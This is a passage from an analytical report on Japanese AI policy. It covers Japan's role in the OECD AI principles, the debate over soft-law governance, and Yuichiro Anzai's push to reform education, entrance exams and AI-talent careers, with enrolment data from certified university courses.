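Sudo and Hirano also took part in the group for Japan. Hirano describes himself in *AI法案とAI制度研究会* ("The AI Bill and the AI Policy Study Group"; Hirano, 2025) as the country's co-representative. Both men were writing the Social Principles at the same time, so ideas could have passed between the group and the Principles in either direction.

The OECD's catalogue entry for the Social Principles matches the principles to the OECD's headings. Comparing both with the ministry's 2017 draft gives a rough test of who might have borrowed from whom.

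| OECD heading | Ministry draft, 2017 | Social Principles, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred values and fairness | Ethics, including dignity and no unfair discrimination | Human-centric principle; fairness |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Transparency |
| Robustness, security and safety | Safety, security, controllability | Security |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
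| Investing in AI research | No separate principle | Innovation |
| Building human capacity | No separate principle | Education and literacy |

The first four rows are consistent with Japanese influence, but the texts could also be alike because they drew on common sources. An interviewee told Wright that the ministry's drafters had combined principles from two American organisations, the engineering body IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Minutes of the later drafting council show members comparing their wording with the European Commission's. By 2019 everyone was working from much the same list of principles. The most distinctive Japanese principle, fair competition, did not become an OECD heading.

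A more specific argument for Japan's influence concerns the form of the principles. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' summary of a March 2021 forum includes a lecture that, judging by the programme, was probably Hirano's. The speaker thought Japan could contribute because it proposed soft law, meaning norms without legal force. This position lay between those of Europe, which favoured precaution, and the United States, which disliked regulating in advance. The argument plausibly explains how Japan could help negotiators agree without supplying much of the wording, though it again comes from the Japanese side.

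The G20 adds little to the case. Japan had planned to ask members to adopt its seven principles at the Osaka summit in June 2019, but the principles they endorsed there were modelled on the OECD's. Japan probably helped get AI principles onto the agenda, since it was the host and had been promoting them for three years.

Japan contributed early and actively to the OECD principles, mainly through the communications ministry and the experts it worked with. The evidence doesn't show that the Social Principles were the model for the OECD principles, or that Anzai took part in the negotiations.

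### The argument over soft law

Japan kept to soft law when generative AI arrived. On 19 April 2024 the government issued guidelines for businesses, again without legal force. They contain ten principles and ask companies to be "focused on human beings", according to *Japan Tells Domestic Tech Sector to Prioritize ‘Human-Centric’ AI Growth*, a PYMNTS article on the draft. The council behind the Social Principles kept meeting after 2019, and at one later session it discussed UNESCO's new recommendation on AI ethics and the obstacles to using AI in government.

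Wright considers the whole approach "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to put off regulation. He points out that the principles have no means of enforcement and leave key terms undefined. He also thinks they direct attention to an ideal future society and away from present discrimination, and he cites a calculation by Arisa Ema, one of the drafters, that only 13.8% of those who created them were women. His evidence on motive is less conclusive. An interviewee said the earlier ministry guidelines were abstract soft law because computer scientists, who thought humans would be unable to control future AI, could not agree with legal scholars, who said humans must control it. That was a compromise between experts, not necessarily a plan to protect industry.

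The usual defence is that laws can't keep up with technology. The economist Noriyuki Yanagawa made this point to a study group of the Japan Deep Learning Association, according to the association's report, *「AIガバナンスとその評価」研究会（第Ⅱ期）第6回 開催報告* (2022). In 2019 and 2021, the economy ministry similarly argued that the government should set goals such as privacy and fair competition and let companies find ways to meet them, because fixed procedures would soon be out of date.

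This is a good argument for keeping technical details out of statutes, but soft law isn't always much faster. Japan's business guidelines came out only a month before the European Union completed its binding AI Act, although the EU had started in 2021 and most of the Act's requirements took effect later. Soft law can also fail to cover new developments. At the 2021 forum, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the speaker wanted to exempt general-purpose AI still under development, for the sake of scientific progress.

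Ogawa (2024), in a University of Tokyo working paper based on interviews and a survey, found that Japanese companies and citizens broadly accepted stricter regulation for riskier uses of AI. The Social Principles do not rank uses by risk, so the same seven principles apply to a film recommendation and a medical diagnosis.

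## What did Anzai want Japan to change in education and careers?

Anzai thought that more courses would not be enough unless Japan also changed how schools sorted pupils and how employers hired and paid people. He set out his views on education most fully on 26 June 2018, when the 2016 council discussed talent as part of its argument over the action plan.

### What he told the council

Officials estimated that Japan was short of 50,000 advanced IT workers and 300,000 general ones. Their existing programmes trained hundreds or thousands of people. Anzai did not dispute the numbers but objected to the council's approach to the problem.

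Anzai began with the division between arts and sciences. Japanese high schools separate pupils early, and he mentioned labels for them such as "private-university arts" and "national-university science" (translated). He said the division had nothing to do with AI talent and existed only because of how Japan organised its education. He did not expect it to disappear easily, since it was built into the social system. At the end of the meeting, Takao Nitta replied that officials could not act on this immediately and would consider it carefully.

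Anzai thought the same was true of employment. He wanted a single solution covering pay, posts, graduates' starting salaries and adult retraining, and he hoped AI could set off a wider change in how people worked.

After about a dozen more people had spoken, Anzai returned to his concern that most of them had described the workers they wanted to use and concluded that Japan should train some. Almost nobody had considered the young person who might study AI hard during the boom and then be "thrown away later" (translated). He argued that encouragement would have limited effect if students couldn't see what pay and position they would get. He also pointed out that some AI graduates would start their own businesses rather than work as engineers for companies.

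Anzai's most specific proposal was about internships for doctoral students. Many companies already offered them, but he wanted companies to pay interns properly, perhaps 600,000 yen a month, and to expect real results in return. The state would give companies the money. He did not say how long the internships should last or how many there should be. He also said the council would have to take some responsibility for the students' later careers.

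At the February 2018 policy meeting, Anzai asked for universities to restructure themselves, including their curricula, and warned that good people were leaving for jobs abroad. Toru Nishikawa of Preferred Networks said at the same meeting that Japanese academics often did not welcome internships.

### Other answers to the shortage

Several people in the June meeting doubted that training was the main answer. Junichi Tsujii wanted to recruit abroad. He said that AI specialists moved around the world but no longer came through Japan, partly because of language and partly because its pay was far too low, especially in universities and public institutes. Hiroto Izumi agreed about recruiting abroad and thought foreign competition would force universities to change. He complained that universities found it hard even to open a new department, because existing departments had to give up student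 places for it and kept a claim on those places afterwards.

Kenichiro Yamanishi of Keidanren thought companies could get applied AI skills faster by teaching AI to good specialists in other fields, while universities trained the most advanced researchers. AIST was already teaching AI to its own scientists. Hiroyuki Yamato, who ran a national institute for ships, ports and aviation, considered even that too slow. His institute was losing money and staff while its workload grew, so he preferred to use programs the AI centres had already written and get them working in about half a year.

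These proposals suit different needs. A country that wants new AI companies needs to train people to invent new methods, but an institute that needs software to inspect harbours may not. Shojiro Nishio, Osaka University's president, criticised the official figures, which counted IT workers. He wanted a separate estimate for AI workers because their work also called for ethics and the humanities.

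Anzai's worry about young people had some support. A representative of RIKEN's AI centre recalled that Japan had trained many life scientists some twenty years earlier and that some of them still could not find proper jobs. But Ichiro Sakata of the University of Tokyo was more optimistic. A colleague who was starting a company in the United States had told him that people with solid technical skills ran almost no career risk, because they could always find a good job elsewhere. Sakata felt that Japan was moving the same way. About 500 students from many fields were taking his university's new Python programming course that term. If he was right about the job market, students needed fewer guarantees than Anzai thought, though Tsujii's remarks on pay suggest that Japan had not yet reached that point.

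### The entrance exam

Anzai had tried to change schools before. According to his Cabinet Office profile, he had chaired the Central Council for Education, which advises the education minister, and then a panel on reforming the link between high schools and universities. In 2014 the Central Council proposed replacing the national entrance exam with one that tested thinking and judgement as well as knowledge. The panel developed the plan in a March 2016 report. The most disputed parts were written answers in Japanese and mathematics, and the use of private English tests that covered speaking and writing.

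The education ministry abandoned both for the first new exam, due in January 2021. In November 2019 it postponed the English tests, after critics argued that pupils from poor families or remote areas would struggle to pay for them and reach the test centres, and that universities could not fairly compare scores from different tests. In December it dropped the written questions. About half a million people sit the exam each year, and critics doubted that markers could grade so many answers consistently in a few weeks. Candidates also have to estimate their own scores before deciding where to apply, which is much harder with written answers.

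These were strong objections to the method, but they did not show that testing thinking was a bad aim. The ministry decided many of the details after Anzai's panel finished, so he was only partly responsible for the failure.

A different change to the exam, the addition of "Information I", succeeded. The subject, which includes programming and data, became compulsory in high schools from fiscal 2022. In *ＡＩ戦略 2019* ("AI Strategy 2019"), the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council (2019), the council of ministers to which Anzai's experts reported, asked the education ministry to study adding it to the common entrance test in fiscal 2024, possibly on computers. The ministers also wanted to allocate subsidies to encourage many more universities to use the subject in admissions, for both arts and science applicants. Candidates first took the Information I test in January 2025, on paper.

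This measure probably did more than any other in the strategy to weaken the division Anzai had complained about, because arts pupils still have to study the subject seriously if a university asks for the score. But private universities can set their own exams, so many arts applicants can still avoid the subject.

### The 2019 targets

The strategy's yearly education targets, for 2025, covered almost everyone. Notes in the text explain how the drafters arrived at most of the numbers.

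| Group | Yearly target | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| High-school graduates, basic literacy | About 1 million | Everyone who graduates |
| University and technical-college students, basic literacy | About 500,000 | Everyone who graduates, in any subject |
| Students who can apply AI in their own field | About 250,000 | Roughly 160,000 in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, plus 30% of 370,000 in the humanities and social sciences |
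| Experts | About 2,000, including 100 at the top level | About 6,000 large companies and 500 industries |
| Working adults | About 1 million | A quarter of the workforce over ten years, minus new graduates |

The method was rough, as the last row shows. The drafters started with a quarter of 60 million workers, or 15 million. They subtracted 5 million new graduates over the decade, who would learn the material at university, and divided the remaining 10 million by ten. The target for experts equals one new expert a year for every three large companies.

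Most of these targets are numbers of people to teach, and those for experts are scaled to the number of companies and industries. None is based on an estimate of how many good jobs there would be. Anzai had objected to setting targets this way in 2018, although his own council had proposed the strategy. The targets do reflect his other argument, since the literacy and applied targets for students include the arts. Yumiko Kajiwara had told the June meeting that fellow members of CSTI also wanted more than scientists and engineers.

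An opinion paper from NIRA, a Japanese think tank, called the plan ambitious by world standards but warned that it could waste a great deal of money. It argued that the government should first work out how AI creates value and how leading companies and universities abroad train or hire people. The Japan Association of New Economy wanted preferential treatment for science students, incentives for companies and better conditions for teachers. Preferential treatment for science students would have reinforced the division that Anzai wanted to remove.

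### Certified courses

AI literacy in this policy means the basic knowledge of data and AI that everyone should have. To spread it, the government certifies university and technical-college programmes in mathematics, data science and AI. Certification began at the literacy level in 2021 and at the applied level in 2022.

Kyosuke Nagata, president of the University of Tsukuba, chaired the group that designed the scheme, and Anzai was an ordinary member. Anzai's Execution Council set up the group on 11 October 2019, and the draft list from that month already had Nagata as chair. By 2026 the education ministry had a six-member committee to review applications, which did not include Anzai.

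The design group's draft report of March 2020 required a literacy programme to carry credit and be open to students in every faculty. The group said students should practise on real data or real problems, and learn about bias, privacy and the limits of AI. It wanted courses to show that the subject was enjoyable and useful. It acknowledged that universities lacked teachers and experience, so they could not yet teach every student.

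A hypothetical history student on such a course might use public data to compare rents in several cities, then ask which neighbourhoods the data left out. At the applied level, she would use similar methods in her own field, such as to sort a large archive of letters. The first course would make her a better-informed citizen and the second might help her in a job, but neither would make her an AI specialist.

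### Places, passes and skills

On paper, Japan has met its two main university targets. By August 2025 the government had certified 592 literacy programmes, with room for about 550,000 students a year, and 366 applied programmes, with room for about 250,000, according to its summary of the scheme. Over the final year, literacy places had risen from about 500,000 and applied places from about 190,000. The education ministry certified another 20 literacy and 28 applied programmes in February 2026, then 47 and 40 that August.

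These figures count places, and the number of students who take them can be much lower. At Kyoto Sangyo University, for example, *2025年度 自己点検・評価（リテラシーレベル）について* ("Self-Assessment for Fiscal 2025, Literacy Level") counts 3,897 students on the literacy course, of whom 3,417 (88%) earned the credit. Its companion, *2025年度 自己点検・評価（応用基礎レベル）について* (2026) ("Applied Level"), shows 2,249 students in the main lecture course but only 181 in the two practical ones. The beginners' practical had 50 places and 29 students. Attending lectures about applying AI is much easier than applying it, so enrolment in the practical courses is probably a better guide to how many students learned to use the methods.

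Humanities students made up 83% of the university's enrolment at the applied level. This supports Anzai's view that an arts background need not keep people out, although the figure also depends on what share of the university's students study humanities. The university plans to give humanities students more support.

Even a pass doesn't necessarily show lasting skill. At Josai International University, 84.1% of students who answered a survey on most of the applied courses said the teaching was clear and they had understood it. But the university found that their grades did not match, and concluded that understanding a class differed from acquiring a skill. Two universities' assessments of themselves can't represent the whole country, but they show why the number of places and students' own impressions aren't enough to judge whether the policy has worked.

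MEXT (2026) describes a plan to reach the target of 2,000 experts a year by strengthening PhD programmes in data science and computer science, but it gives little information about how many experts Japan now produces.

Japan looks worse in international comparisons. At a symposium, education ministry official Imagawa (2026) presented the business school IMD's 2025 digital competitiveness ranking, which placed Japan 30th of 69 economies overall and 65th for digital and technical skills. The ranking is a poor test of the certified courses, because students who entered university when the scheme began in 2021 did not normally graduate until March 2025. Imagawa also cited a 2019 estimate that Japan could be short of 545,000 advanced IT workers by 2030 if too few people retrained. This estimate can't be compared directly with the 2018 figure of 50,000, because it projects further ahead and assumes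 that retraining stalls.

### Pay and careers

Anzai got much of what he wanted on courses and exams, but the strategy did far less about pay. Its education measures have deadlines and usually a responsible ministry. It lists internationally competitive pay for talented people among the things the government expected from the private sector, with no date or amount.

To connect courses with jobs, the ministers wanted employers to consider certified courses when hiring, for example by adding a space for them on application forms, and gave officials until fiscal 2020 to promote this. Students would then have something to show employers, but far less than the predictable salary and position that Anzai had described. A certified course also won't distinguish students much if half a million a year can list one.

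Under the strategy, the education and economy ministries were to promote research internships for people with advanced mathematical training. The strategy did not adopt his figure of 600,000 yen a month or commit the state to paying the wages.
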